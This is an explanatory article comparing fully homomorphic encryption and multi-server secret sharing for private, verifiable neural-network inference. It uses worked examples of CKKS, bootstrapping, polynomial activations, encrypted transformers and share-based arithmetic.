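# Private and verifiable neural-network inference on untrusted servers: secret sharing compared with fully homomorphic encryption

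## The setting: private inputs on servers that may snoop or cheat

Private neural-network inference means running a trained neural network without letting the machine that runs it read the input data. For example, a small clinic may want a network to classify a CT scan of a patient's head as showing a bleed or not, but have no hardware that could run the network, so it rents a server. Deleting the patient's name from the file is not enough to keep the patient anonymous. According to *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review of privacy methods in medicine (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026), the anatomy of the face and skull in a head CT scan can identify a person without any label. An ordinary encrypted connection protects the scan only in transit, since the server has to decrypt it before it can compute anything. The server may also return a wrong answer, and a clinic that cannot run the network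 has no obvious way to tell.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a single server compute on the encrypted scan without being able to decrypt it. Secret sharing splits the scan into random-looking pieces and distributes them among several servers. The servers compute the answer together and could reconstruct the scan only by pooling their pieces.

*PRICE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states the usual objections that secret sharing makes the servers exchange a lot of data at every layer of the network and that FHE takes a lot of computation and memory. Its system for classifying images from mobile devices instead has a trusted machine, such as a gateway inside a hospital, run most of the network on the unencrypted image, and encrypts only the input of the last layer. This suits an organisation that owns such a machine, but the clinic here does not own one.

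### Who holds what

The clinic is the client, which supplies the private input and receives the answer. The servers run the computation using the model owner's trained weights (the numbers set during training).

The server and the model owner are usually the same company. *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, describes the standard setting, in which the client holds an input x, the server holds a network f, and the client should learn f(x). The company won't send f to the client because the network is its product. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) describes the FHE version, in which the server keeps its weights unencrypted, the client sends an encrypted input, and the server returns an encrypted prediction that only the client can decrypt.

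Sometimes the model owner does not want to run servers either, so the weights also need protection from the servers. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (Li, Chow and colleagues, 2020) has the owner split the weights between two servers, just as the client splits its query. This arrangement is more awkward with FHE. Li and colleagues object that the owner would have to encrypt the model separately under each client's key, and any client who obtained the copy encrypted under their key could decrypt the model. *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) avoids this by keeping the decryption key in a sealed hardware component inside the server, but this requires trusting the hardware.

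The weights may also be public. People rent servers for open models because the models are large. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate of $0.55–1 million for the cluster that the open model Kimi K3 needs. When the weights are public, nobody has to hide them, and the client knows exactly which function it asked for. This makes the answer much easier to check.

The number of servers also varies. Among the secret-sharing systems that Mann and colleagues cover, SecureML uses two servers, which two competing cloud providers might run, and Falcon uses three. A few systems use four. Chameleon adds to the client and server a helper that prepares random numbers in advance but takes no part in the inference.

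### Linear and nonlinear layers

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. In a linear layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the layer computes y = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. A convolution, the usual layer for images, slides a small grid of weights across the image and takes the weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. This can also be written as a matrix product, so both kinds of layer use only addition and multiplication.

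A stack of purely linear layers would collapse into one linear layer, so designers put nonlinear functions in between. The commonest in image networks is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Transformers, the networks behind language models, often use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. They also use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

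$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

These functions involve comparisons, exponentials and divisions. FHE for real numbers and secret sharing directly support only addition and multiplication, so everything else requires a polynomial approximation or a special protocol. In ordinary language-model inference, matrix products make up most of the computation, as Merbaum and colleagues note. Under cryptography, the nonlinear layers take most of the time instead. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) cites one baseline, computed jointly by several parties, in which these layers took more than 85% of the time, and a system using homomorphic encryption in which they took around 60%.

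The same survey uses "linear" a little loosely. It counts the matrix products inside attention (the part of a transformer that relates words to one another) as linear, although both factors depend on the client's input. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder than multiplying a hidden number by a known one, so these products need separate treatment later.

### Real numbers as integers modulo a number

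Secret sharing works with integers modulo some fixed number: after each addition or multiplication one keeps only the remainder on division by that number, as a clock does with hours. The method needs a finite set of values because only then can one draw a random number with every value equally likely, and such a number completely hides whatever one adds to it. Pixels and weights are real numbers, however. Fixed-point encoding translates them by multiplying with a scale and rounding. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula for a real number a,

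$$\bar{a} = \text{round}(a \cdot 2^f) \bmod 2^\ell,$$

where f is the number of binary digits kept after the point (16 in that system) and 2^ℓ is the modulus. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range. *ReDASH* (2025) has the smallest possible illustration: modulo 5, the numbers 0, 1, 2, −2, −1 become 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

To see what happens in a multiplication, let the modulus be 256 and f = 2, so the scale is 4.

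- 1.75 becomes 7. −1.25 becomes −5, which modulo 256 is 251.
- Their sum is 258, which leaves 2, and 2/4 = 0.5. This is correct.
- Their product is 7 × 251 = 1757, which leaves 221. That lies in the upper half, so it stands for 221 − 256 = −35.
- Each factor brought in a scale of 4, so the product carries a scale of 16, and −35/16 = −2.1875. This is also correct.

Before the next layer, the scale has to come back down to 4. Dividing −35 by 4 and rounding gives −9, which stands for −2.25. This step, called truncation, introduces a small error (0.0625 here). It is trivial when the number is visible but needs some care when nobody can see it. The constant b in a linear layer must have the same larger scale as the products to which the server adds it, and ReDASH encodes it that way in one of its two schemes.

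The more dangerous error is wrap-around. With f = 4, the same two factors become 28 and −20, and their product, −560, does not fit between −128 and 127. The remainder is 208, which stands for −48 and decodes to −0.1875. The arithmetic produces no warning of the error. Real systems therefore use much larger moduli, often 2^64, which fits a processor's native integers. Some, such as *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), work modulo a prime instead and round in the same way after each product.

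Maverick can use a modulus of only 31 bits because its client computes the nonlinear steps itself in floating point and re-encodes the numbers before each matrix product. Merbaum and colleagues found that the encoding changed perplexity, a score of how well a language model predicts text, by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and by 0.2% for Llama 4. The loss can therefore be tiny, but even a server that does everything right will return a slightly different output from the original network's.

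### Hiding the input, hiding the weights, getting the right answer

The clinic wants to hide its scan and get the right answer. If the model is proprietary, its owner also wants to hide the weights. People often use the word "secure" for all three goals without distinguishing them, but a system can achieve any one without the others.

Mann and colleagues distinguish systems by what they keep secret. Nearly all aim to hide the input, the result and the weights, but only some hide the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers. Protocols in which the parties exchange messages after every layer assume that everyone knows the architecture, and Liu and Zhang also allow the number and size of the layers to become known. No cryptography can hide the weights completely, because the answers carry information about the network. A client who sends enough queries may be able to approximate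 the weights or find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

Keeping the input private does not guarantee a correct answer. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, give an example that applies to the clinic. Suppose the network ends with a score of the form ⟨x, w₁⟩ + w₂, a weighted sum of the private values x plus a constant, and the server supplies the weights. A server that sets w₁ to zero returns w₂ whatever the client sent. If w₂ happens to mean "no bleed", every patient gets a clean result, which is worthless even though the server has learned nothing about any scan. Viand and colleagues add that such a server could even attach a valid proof that it had evaluated the agreed formula, since the formula lets the server choose the weights.

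Under FHE, a server that returns a wrong answer can also compromise the secrecy of the input. It can send back a deliberately damaged ciphertext that decrypts correctly under some secret keys and fails under others. If the client then complains or repeats the request, the server learns something about the client's key. Viand and colleagues point to practical attacks of this kind on all the major FHE schemes.

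There is decent evidence that some commercial servers return wrong answers, though it comes from services without any cryptography, where the provider reads everything. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three resellers of access to well-known language models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a fingerprint test of whether the advertised model was answering. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed fingerprint does not prove intent, and three resellers may not represent the whole market.

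*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that saves on hardware by billing for a model with 405 billion parameters while quietly running one with 70 billion, or a lower-precision version. *API-TAIL* (2026) observes that if the provider does this for only a fraction of requests, no single response reveals it. Wrong answers can also come from plain faults, which matter to the clinic about as much as fraud does. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the developers of the Kimi models, reports widespread differences between their own service and those of other companies hosting the same open weights, and traces many of the odd benchmark scores to wrongly set generation parameters.

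### Semi-honest and malicious servers, alone and together

Cryptographers describe a threat by what a misbehaving party may do. A semi-honest server follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it sees. A malicious server may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by returning false results. The clinic does not need to check a semi-honest server's answer, because by definition the server computes it as agreed.

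Mann and colleagues found that most work on private inference assumes semi-honest parties. Viand and colleagues grant that this can be reasonable, for instance where a company uses FHE only to comply with a regulation, or where trusted institutions cooperate on their own data. But they object that an outsider may break into the server, so the assumption can fail even when the operator is honest. *Efficient and Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Convolutional Computation for CNN Inference with Untrusted Clouds* (2025) instead assumes that the cloud server may try to steal the input and may return incorrect results, so the client runs a check and recovers an answer only if the check passes.

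When there are several servers, they may also collude by pooling what they hold, and enough colluding servers can reconstruct the client's input. The non-collusion assumption is that no more than a stated number of servers will do this. Li and colleagues defend it for their two servers on the ground that most providers would not risk their reputation. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) argues instead that malicious parties have strong incentives to collude in real deployments. The reputation argument looks weak in one respect, because two operators who exchange files in private leave no trace in the answer, so the client may never learn that they colluded.

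Protocols also differ in how many servers may be corrupt. Under an honest majority, more than half of the servers follow the protocol and keep their pieces to themselves. Under a dishonest majority, all but one may be corrupt and under common control. Three servers with one corrupt still have an honest majority, but two servers with one corrupt do not, so protecting a two-server setup against cheating requires dishonest-majority techniques, which generally have higher overhead. The helper-assisted design allows all but one of the main servers to be malicious, but it needs an extra helper that stays semi-honest and does not collude with them. If every server in a secret-sharing scheme colludes, nothing protects the input. With FHE on a single server, the secrecy of the scan depends instead on the encryption and on how the clinic reacts to a bad answer.

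## Neural networks on encrypted data: fully homomorphic encryption

FHE hides a number by adding random-looking quantities to it. The client can later subtract nearly all of them, leaving a small random error called noise. Without this noise, a server that could guess the messages in enough ciphertexts could work out the secret key by solving linear equations. But the noise grows as the server computes, which causes much of FHE's overhead.

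Kun (2024) describes Learning With Errors, the simplest form of this encryption that FHE schemes use. The secret key is a random list of perhaps 800 zeros and ones. To encrypt a message, the client draws 800 random 32-bit integers, takes their dot product with the key, and adds the message and a little noise. The ciphertext is the list of random integers and this sum. The message is in the top bits of a 32-bit number, where small noise does not change it.

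Here is a toy version with a key of three numbers, arithmetic modulo 1000 and messages multiplied by 100.

- The key is (1, 0, 1). To encrypt 3, the client draws (417, 52, 868). The dot product is 1285, which leaves 285. Adding 300 for the message and 2 for the noise gives 587.
- To encrypt 4, it draws (90, 311, 635). The dot product is 725, and adding 400 and a noise of −1 leaves 124.
- The server adds the two ciphertexts entry by entry and gets the list (507, 363, 503) and the sum 711.
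- The client takes the dot product of the new list with its key, which leaves 10, and subtracts it from 711. The result is 701, or 7.01.

The server has added 3 and 4 without seeing either. A scheme for exact integers would now round 7.01 to 7. CKKS, which Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017, keeps the 7.01 and treats the noise as another rounding error, like those of fixed-point encoding. This suits neural networks, which usually tolerate small errors.

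### Keys, polynomials and slots

Using a list of 800 random numbers for every encrypted number would be very wasteful. CKKS uses polynomials instead, so one ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers. Each polynomial has N coefficients, which are integers modulo a large number Q. Products are reduced using the rule X^N = −1, so they also have at most N coefficients. These polynomials form the ring Z_Q[X]/(X^N + 1).

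The client randomly chooses a secret key s, a polynomial with small coefficients, typically −1, 0 and 1. It also prepares evaluation keys, which contain s² and rearranged copies of s, all encrypted under s. The server needs these keys for multiplications and rotations, but cannot decrypt anything with them.

To encrypt a message polynomial m, the client draws a random polynomial a and a noise polynomial e with small coefficients. The ciphertext is the pair

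$$(c_0, c_1) = (-a \cdot s + m + e,\; a).$$

Whoever knows s can compute c₀ + c₁·s, in which the two terms with a cancel and m + e remains.

Before encrypting its pixels, the client must encode them as a polynomial. In the smallest case of the CKKS encoding, N = 2, the rule is X² = −1, which is also the rule for the imaginary unit i. The product of 1 + X and 3 + 2X is 1 + 5X, just as the product of 1 + i and 3 + 2i is 1 + 5i, so a polynomial can stand for one complex number. For larger N, a polynomial stands for N/2 complex numbers, called slots, which are its values at half of the roots of X^N + 1. The other roots are the complex conjugates of these, so the values there add no information. Adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their values slot by slot. The client finds the polynomial that has its numbers as slot values, multiplies it by a scale Δ and rounds the coefficients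 to integers.

In their paper on running the language model Llama 3 8B under encryption, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use N = 2^16, which gives each ciphertext 32,768 slots. One 512 × 512-pixel slice of the clinic's CT scan would fill eight ciphertexts of this size.

### Multiplying, rescaling and rotating

To add two ciphertexts, the server adds the two pairs part by part, as in the toy example. To multiply a ciphertext by weights it knows, the server encodes the weights as a polynomial and multiplies both parts of the ciphertext by that polynomial.

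Multiplying two ciphertexts takes more work. If the pairs are (c₀, c₁) and (d₀, d₁), the product of what they decrypt to is

$$(c_0 + c_1 s)(d_0 + d_1 s) = c_0 d_0 + (c_0 d_1 + c_1 d_0)\,s + c_1 d_1\, s^2.$$

This product has three parts, and the next multiplication would add more. The server therefore uses the evaluation key for s² to turn the last part into an ordinary pair, which it adds to the other two. Cryptographers call this step relinearisation.

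As in fixed-point arithmetic, the product of two numbers at scale Δ has scale Δ², and rescaling returns it to about Δ. The large modulus Q is a product of many smaller moduli, each about as large as Δ. To rescale, the server divides the ciphertext by one of these moduli, rounds, and continues with the smaller Q. The ciphertext's level is the number of divisions still available, and at level 0 the server cannot multiply any more.

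Fan and colleagues use a chain of moduli with a depth of 37 and about 59 bits per modulus. A ciphertext at the top of the chain therefore has coefficients about 2,200 bits long and takes up about 36 MB. A longer chain would allow more multiplications, but it would also increase Q, which weakens the encryption unless N increases too, and a larger N slows every operation.

Rotation shifts the slots cyclically, so that slot 1 receives what was in slot 2, and so on. Additions and multiplications act within each slot, so only rotation can bring numbers from different slots together. A rotation uses up no level, but it requires an evaluation key made for that shift.

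In this example, the server computes the dot product of an input x = (0.5, −1, 2, 1.5) and known weights w = (2, 1, 0.5, −1), which is −0.5, and then squares it. The ciphertext has four slots, a scale of 2^40 and three levels.

| Step | Slots | Scale | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client encrypts x | 0.5, −1, 2, 1.5 | 2^40 | 3 |
| The server multiplies by w | 1, −1, 1, −1.5 | 2^80 | 3 |
| It rescales | 1, −1, 1, −1.5 | 2^40 | 2 |
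| It adds a copy rotated by two | 2, −2.5, 2, −2.5 | 2^40 | 2 |
| It adds a copy rotated by one | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 2^40 | 2 |
| It squares the ciphertext | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2^80 | 2 |
| It rescales | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2^40 | 1 |

One weighted sum and one square have used two of the three levels, so the server could still compute the weighted sums of a second layer but could not square them.

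A real layer has many outputs, and repeating this procedure for each row of the weight matrix would take a lot of rotations. Fan and colleagues describe the usual alternative, which works along the diagonals of the matrix:

$$Ax = \sum_{k=0}^{D-1} D_k(A) \odot \rho^k(x)$$

Here D_k(A) is the k-th diagonal (wrapping around at the edge), ρ^k(x) is the input rotated by k slots, and ⊙ multiplies slot by slot. With this method, a 4 × 4 matrix needs three rotations instead of eight, and the four outputs are in neighbouring slots, ready for the next layer. The arrangement of numbers in the slots is called packing. Much of the recent speedup has come from better packing, which does not affect the accuracy of the answer.

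### Bootstrapping

A deep network needs far more levels than any modulus chain provides. When a CKKS ciphertext runs out of levels, the server refreshes it by bootstrapping.

1. The server takes the exhausted ciphertext, whose coefficients are numbers modulo the last small modulus q₀, and treats them as numbers modulo the large Q. This brings the levels back but spoils the message. Decryption would now give the message plus unknown multiples of q₀, which the reduction modulo q₀ used to remove.
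2. It moves the coefficients of the hidden polynomial into the slots by computing a Fourier transform on the encrypted data.
3. It applies to every slot a polynomial that approximates a sine wave with period q₀. Close to any multiple of q₀, the sine is almost proportional to the distance from that multiple. The unwanted multiples therefore drop out and the message remains.
4. It moves the results back from the slots into the coefficients.

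These steps consist of multiplications and rotations, so they use up a good part of the levels they restore. They also add some error. In pilot tests, Fan and colleagues measured an absolute error of roughly 10⁻⁴ at an ordinary bootstrapping position. The sine trick works only while the message is small compared with q₀, so a value that has grown too large comes out wrong.

Choosing where to bootstrap requires planning, because bootstrapping each ciphertext takes time and operations are slower at high levels than at low ones. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) improved the plan for generating text with Llama 3 8B by allowing bootstraps inside nonlinear layers as well as between layers. It computes the plan for one block of the network and reuses it for all the others. The resulting plan roughly halved the time spent on bootstrapping.

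### Replacing ReLU, softmax and normalisation

ReLU is not a polynomial, so the server cannot compute it by adding and multiplying. Its output depends on whether the input is negative, which encryption hides from the server.

CryptoNets, a 2016 system from Microsoft Research, avoided the problem by using x² as the activation function. The network recognised handwritten digits with about 99% accuracy. A run took minutes on a PC but could process thousands of images at once. CryptoNets was older than CKKS and used a scheme for exact integers. It had so few layers that it needed no bootstrapping. But squaring does not suit deep networks, because a value of 2 becomes 256 after three squarings and has more than 300 digits after ten.

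Later systems mostly keep the original function and approximate it by a polynomial on a limited interval. The degree of the polynomial depends on the width of the interval, the accepted error and the smoothness of the function. Fan and colleagues give a standard bound under which the degree grows in proportion to the width. ReLU is hard to approximate because it has a corner at zero. Bernstein's classical result on approximating |x| implies that a polynomial within 0.01 of ReLU needs a degree of about 140 between −10 and 10, and about 1,400 between −100 and 100. Evaluating a polynomial of degree d takes around log₂ d levels, so every layer would use eight levels for the narrower interval and eleven for the wider one.

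Smooth functions are easier to approximate with polynomials. Llama models use SiLU, which multiplies x by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Fan and colleagues needed an average polynomial degree of 64 per layer to approximate SiLU with an error of 2^(−12).

Normalisation layers keep the numbers in a network at a steady size. Llama's version, RMSNorm, divides each vector by the square root of its mean square, so the server needs a polynomial approximation of 1/√x. These polynomials have an average degree above 200, but the server evaluates them for only one number per token (a word or piece of a word). SiLU takes longer, despite its lower-degree polynomials, because it acts on 14,336 numbers per token.

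Softmax needs exponentials, a division and, for numerical safety, the largest score in the list. Fan and colleagues use a method by Cho and colleagues that relies on the identity

$$\text{softmax}(2x)_i = \frac{\text{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \text{softmax}(x)_j^2}.$$

The server divides the scores by 2^k, which makes them small enough for a low-degree approximation of the exponential. It then squares and normalises the result k times to undo the division. For example, softmax(1, 0) is about (0.731, 0.269). The squares are 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing each by their sum gives (0.881, 0.119), which is softmax(2, 0). Most layers of Llama 3 8B need two rounds, and the last layer needs five. The server subtracts a fixed public estimate of the largest score, because finding the actual largest score would require comparisons.

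### When a value leaves the range

Each of these polynomials is accurate only on the interval it was fitted to. The cubic 0.5 + 0.15x − 0.0016x³ stays within about 0.12 of the sigmoid between −8 and 8. At x = 16 the sigmoid is almost 1, but the cubic gives −3.65, which is not a valid probability. Polynomials of higher degree fit better inside the interval but can be much worse outside it. For example, a polynomial of degree 10 that stays between −1 and 1 for x from −8 to 8 can exceed 7,000 at x = 12.

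The next layer then applies its own polynomial to the wrong number, which may be far outside that polynomial's interval too. If the values get large enough, the next bootstrap also fails. The server cannot detect these errors because it sees only ciphertexts, so it can send the clinic a meaningless result even when it does exactly what it agreed to do.

Designers choose the intervals by running the unencrypted model on sample data and recording the extremes. Fan and colleagues then widen each interval by a factor of 1.2. They compared the intermediate values for two collections of English text, WikiText-2 and C4, and found no general shift in size, though some positions in the network did differ. They say this does not guarantee that every input will stay in range. The margin seems thin for a medical network, because unusual scans are the most likely to produce extreme values, and a clinic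 presumably cares more about those than about most others.

Wider intervals are safer but need higher-degree polynomials. Another approach is to shrink the extreme values. In language models, a few coordinates are often much larger than the rest and determine the interval for all of them. Fan and colleagues multiply the hidden vectors by an orthogonal matrix (a geometric rotation, unrelated to slot rotation), which spreads a large coordinate over many. Where they can, they build the matrix into the weights beforehand, so it adds no encrypted work. The opening tokens of a text also tend to produce huge values. An earlier system by Park and colleagues puts a fixed, public prefix before every prompt to absorb them.

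Accepting larger errors also reduces computation. Fan and colleagues added random errors to the unencrypted model to measure how much it could tolerate, then chose a separate error limit for each kind of function. This reduced the average polynomial degree for SiLU from 64 to 23, and the time for SiLU in one layer from 0.36 to 0.15 seconds. However, the random errors were a poor predictor of the damage caused by the actual polynomials. The search for error limits allowed perplexity to rise by 0.001, but with the finished polynomials it rose by about 0.12, from 12.67 to 12.79. The strict error limit of 2^(−12) led to almost the same increase, so the relaxed limits can't be the main cause.

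### Small models and the HEIR compiler

Choosing intervals, packing and bootstrapping positions by hand takes an expert. Google's HEIR is a compiler that turns an ordinary program into one that works on encrypted data. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, who helps to develop it, gives running times for four small models on a single processor thread:

- A credit card fraud detector with three layers takes 2 seconds.
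- A detector of anomalies in network traffic takes 30 seconds.
- A recommender model adapted for encryption takes 5 minutes.
- A convolutional network with ten layers that recognises a spoken keyword takes 20 minutes.

The fraud detector is close to an ideal case for CKKS. Its 82 input features fit into one ciphertext, it uses smooth sigmoid activations, and it is shallow enough to need no bootstrapping. Even so, it runs 4,000 times slower than on unencrypted data, where it takes about half a millisecond. The client has little work to do, since encryption took 19 milliseconds and decryption half a millisecond. Encryption reduced the precision of the final result by about two bits, and the prediction in Kun's sample run was correct. The three larger models need 60–90 GiB of memory.

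Graphics processors (GPUs) make encrypted inference much faster. Kun says colleagues ran the recommender model in about half a second on one GPU similar to an Nvidia H100. That is 50 times slower than the unencrypted model, but the comparison favours encryption because the unencrypted model ran on an ordinary processor.

A clinic could not yet use HEIR on its own. Preparing a trained model for it still takes manual work, and Kun admits that trading precision against speed requires expertise in homomorphic encryption. The keyword network is convolutional, like many image classifiers, so it gives a rough idea of what to expect for the CT scan, though a network that detects bleeds would probably be larger.

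### Transformers under encryption

Transformers are much larger, and in attention they multiply encrypted numbers by each other. The server compares every token with the others by multiplying two matrices, the queries and keys, which are both encrypted because they come from the client's text. It then uses the scores to combine a third encrypted matrix, the values. Multiplying ciphertexts together requires relinearisation, and lining up the right entries takes many rotations.

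THOR and MOAI, both from 2025, run BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters that classifies text but does not generate it. *EncryptedLLM*, from the same year, ran GPT-2, an early text generator, on a GPU more than 200 times faster than a CPU version. In 2026, Fan and colleagues released Themis, open code for Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The times below for the first four systems come from Fan and colleagues, and the figure for Cachemir comes from Yu and colleagues.

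| System | Model | Hardware | Work done | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | one A100 GPU | 128 encrypted tokens | 602 s |
| MOAI | BERT-base | one H200 GPU | 128 encrypted tokens | 141 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | eight RTX 4090 GPUs | 4,096 tokens, of which the last 128 encrypted | 85 s |
| Themis | Llama 3 8B | one H100 GPU | 128 encrypted tokens | 366 s |
| Cachemir | Llama 3 8B | GPU | one new output token | under 100 s |

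Fan and colleagues warn against computing speed ratios from these numbers, because the models, the hardware and the amount of encrypted text differ. For a fairer comparison, they adapted THOR's packing to Llama 3 8B and ran it on the same GPU with the same encryption parameters as Themis. This version took 1,652 seconds, 4.5 times as long as Themis.

Most of the gain came from preparing the weights faster. With THOR's packing, the server spent more time preparing the weights than multiplying by them. The server has to encode weights as polynomials before it can multiply ciphertexts by them, and the adapted layout required 425,984 such polynomials in every layer. Themis arranges the data so that the server can use a prepared polynomial for several ciphertexts, which cut the preparation time for one layer from 30 seconds to about 1 second.

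These measurements also complicate the rule that nonlinear layers take most of the time under cryptography. In the THOR version, matrix products took about three quarters of a layer's running time, and the nonlinear functions took 9%. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) also lists efficient encrypted matrix multiplication as a substantial technical challenge. The nonlinear functions do add time indirectly, because they use up many of the levels that bootstrapping must restore. In the Themis layer that Fan and colleagues profiled, bootstrapping took 2.3 of 11.1 seconds.

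The evidence is weaker on accuracy than on speed. Fan and colleagues compare systems only on time. For Themis, the perplexity of 12.79 comes from running the polynomials without encryption on eight short text samples totaling 1,016 tokens. The results table has only a placeholder, "XXX", for the encrypted run. The Themis paper does report that in a separate test with one prompt, three encrypted runs all produced the expected next token. This is encouraging, but it cannot show how often the encrypted model would differ from the original over a long answer.

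The 366 seconds also cover only one pass through the prompt. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all earlier ones. Ordinary systems store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. This is harder under encryption because the cache grows with every token, while earlier packing methods assumed a fixed size.

Cachemir solves this with a layout that lets the server append new entries with almost no extra computation. The model generates text one token at a time, and a token's vector of a few thousand numbers would leave most of a ciphertext's slots empty. Cachemir fills them with interleaved copies of the vector so that the server can process several diagonals of a weight matrix at once. In Yu and colleagues' small example, with four numbers in eight slots, this reduces the work from six rotations and two levels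 to three rotations and one level. On ordinary processors, Cachemir was 49 times faster than MOAI and 67 times faster than THOR. But those two were not designed for generating text, so much of the difference comes from having a cache at all. At 100 seconds per token, an answer of 100 tokens would still take close to three hours.

### Bel-0

On 30 November 2026 Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography group in Leuven, opened an encrypted language model called Bel-0 to the public. De Poorter (2026) announced in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and begins to answer within five seconds. It generates 1.7 tokens per second according to *Current limitations*, a chapter of Belfort's white paper on the system, so a 100-token answer takes about a minute. The announcement rounds this speed to two tokens per second.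 Belfort suggests using Bel-0 for jobs that can wait, such as classifying documents or summarising records overnight.

Bel-0 handles at most 513 tokens per request, counting both prompt and answer. The prompt can have at most 128 tokens, which is enough for a short paragraph but not for a patient's file. The encrypted KV cache has to stay in GPU memory and grows with every token, so Belfort fixed the length to keep the cache compact. A longer context would require spreading the prompt and the cache over several ciphertexts, adapting attention to work across them and adjusting the precision again. For the same reason, Bel-0 keeps no history between requests, since each request in a conversation would have to include the encrypted history.

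The preview also serves only one user at a time, which makes each request expensive. Belfort estimates from benchmarks that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million tokens. It plans to offer shared access in 2027.

The network traffic for each query is too small to be an obstacle. A request adds about 0.5 MB, nearly all of it the encrypted prompt, and a 100-token answer sent token by token brings the total to 1.4 MB. The evaluation keys are much larger, at about 45 GB for each secret key. Every client with its own secret key has to upload its evaluation keys once, which takes an hour at 100 megabits per second. A provider with a thousand such clients would have to store 45 TB of keys.

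Belfort avoided this in the preview by giving all users the same secret key, and it published the seed from which anyone can generate that key. The preview therefore offers no privacy against someone who obtains a ciphertext. De Poorter announced that only the user holds the key, which is how the system is meant to work later, but also told people to use only test data in the preview. According to Belfort, testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, and future versions will generate a key on each user's device. Even then, the encryption will protect only the contents of the prompt and the answer. The server will still see when each request arrives, how large it is and which network address it came from, and it could run a different model without the client being able to tell.

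## Neural networks on secret shares: several servers that must not collude

Arithmetic on secret shares adds no noise, so the servers never have to bootstrap, and they compute on ordinary integers. But they have to exchange messages, mostly at the nonlinear layers. The way the client splits its numbers determines how many servers would have to collude to recover the input.

### Additive, replicated and Shamir sharing

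In additive sharing, the client splits x into random numbers that add up to x modulo some fixed number. To share 7 between two servers modulo 101, it draws a random number for server 1, say 62, and sends server 2 the difference 7 − 62 = −55, which is 46 modulo 101. Server 1 learns nothing about x because its number was drawn independently of x. Server 2 learns nothing either, because for every possible x exactly one draw would have led to 46, and all draws were equally likely. With n servers, recovering x takes all n shares, so x can't be recovered if any server loses its share.

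Replicated sharing is common with three servers. The client again writes x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but gives each server two of the three pieces: x₁ and x₂ to server 1, x₂ and x₃ to server 2, x₃ and x₁ to server 3. Each server lacks one piece and so learns nothing about x, but any two servers together have all three pieces.

In Shamir sharing, the secret number is the value at zero of a random polynomial. For a threshold of k servers, the polynomial has degree k − 1, and server i receives its value at i. With k = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. To hide 7, the client might randomly choose a slope of 30, which gives the line 7 + 30z, and send 37, 67 and 97 to three servers. Any two points determine the line, so servers 1 and 2 can compute 2 × 37 − 67 = 7. Server 1 alone cannot recover the secret, because for every possible secret there is a line that passes through 37 at z = 1.

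| Scheme | Each server holds | Servers that can recover x | Servers that learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, n servers | 1 number | all n | up to n − 1 |
| Replicated, 3 servers | 2 numbers | any 2 | 1 |
| Shamir, threshold k | 1 number | any k | up to k − 1 |

### Linear layers without messages

Suppose the client has also shared y = 5, as 90 and 16. The servers need to compute 4x + 2y + 1, where 4, 2 and 1 are public. Server 1 computes 4 × 62 + 2 × 90 + 1 = 429, which leaves 25. Server 2 computes 4 × 46 + 2 × 16 = 216, which leaves 14. The two results add up to 39, which is 4 × 7 + 2 × 5 + 1, and the servers exchanged no messages. Only Server 1 adds the constant, because it would count twice if both did.

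The same works for a whole layer:

$$W(x_1 + x_2) + b = (Wx_1 + b) + Wx_2$$

Each server runs the layer on its own share as if the share were an image. Replicated and Shamir shares work the same way, except that with Shamir shares every server adds the constant, because adding it to every share shifts the whole polynomial by that amount. If the clinic uses a public model, the servers can therefore compute the convolutions without communicating, except for the truncation that follows them.

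If the weights are secret too, the servers hold them as shares and have to multiply one shared number by another. With additive shares, the product (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) contains the terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, which neither server can compute alone.

### Multiplying with Beaver triples

Donald Beaver's method from 1991 gets around this with random numbers prepared in advance. A Beaver triple consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab. The servers subtract a from x and b from y, and then open the differences, which means that they send each other their shares of them. From then on, both know d = x − a and e = y − b. Since x = d + a and y = e + b,

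$$xy = de + d\,b + e\,a + c.$$

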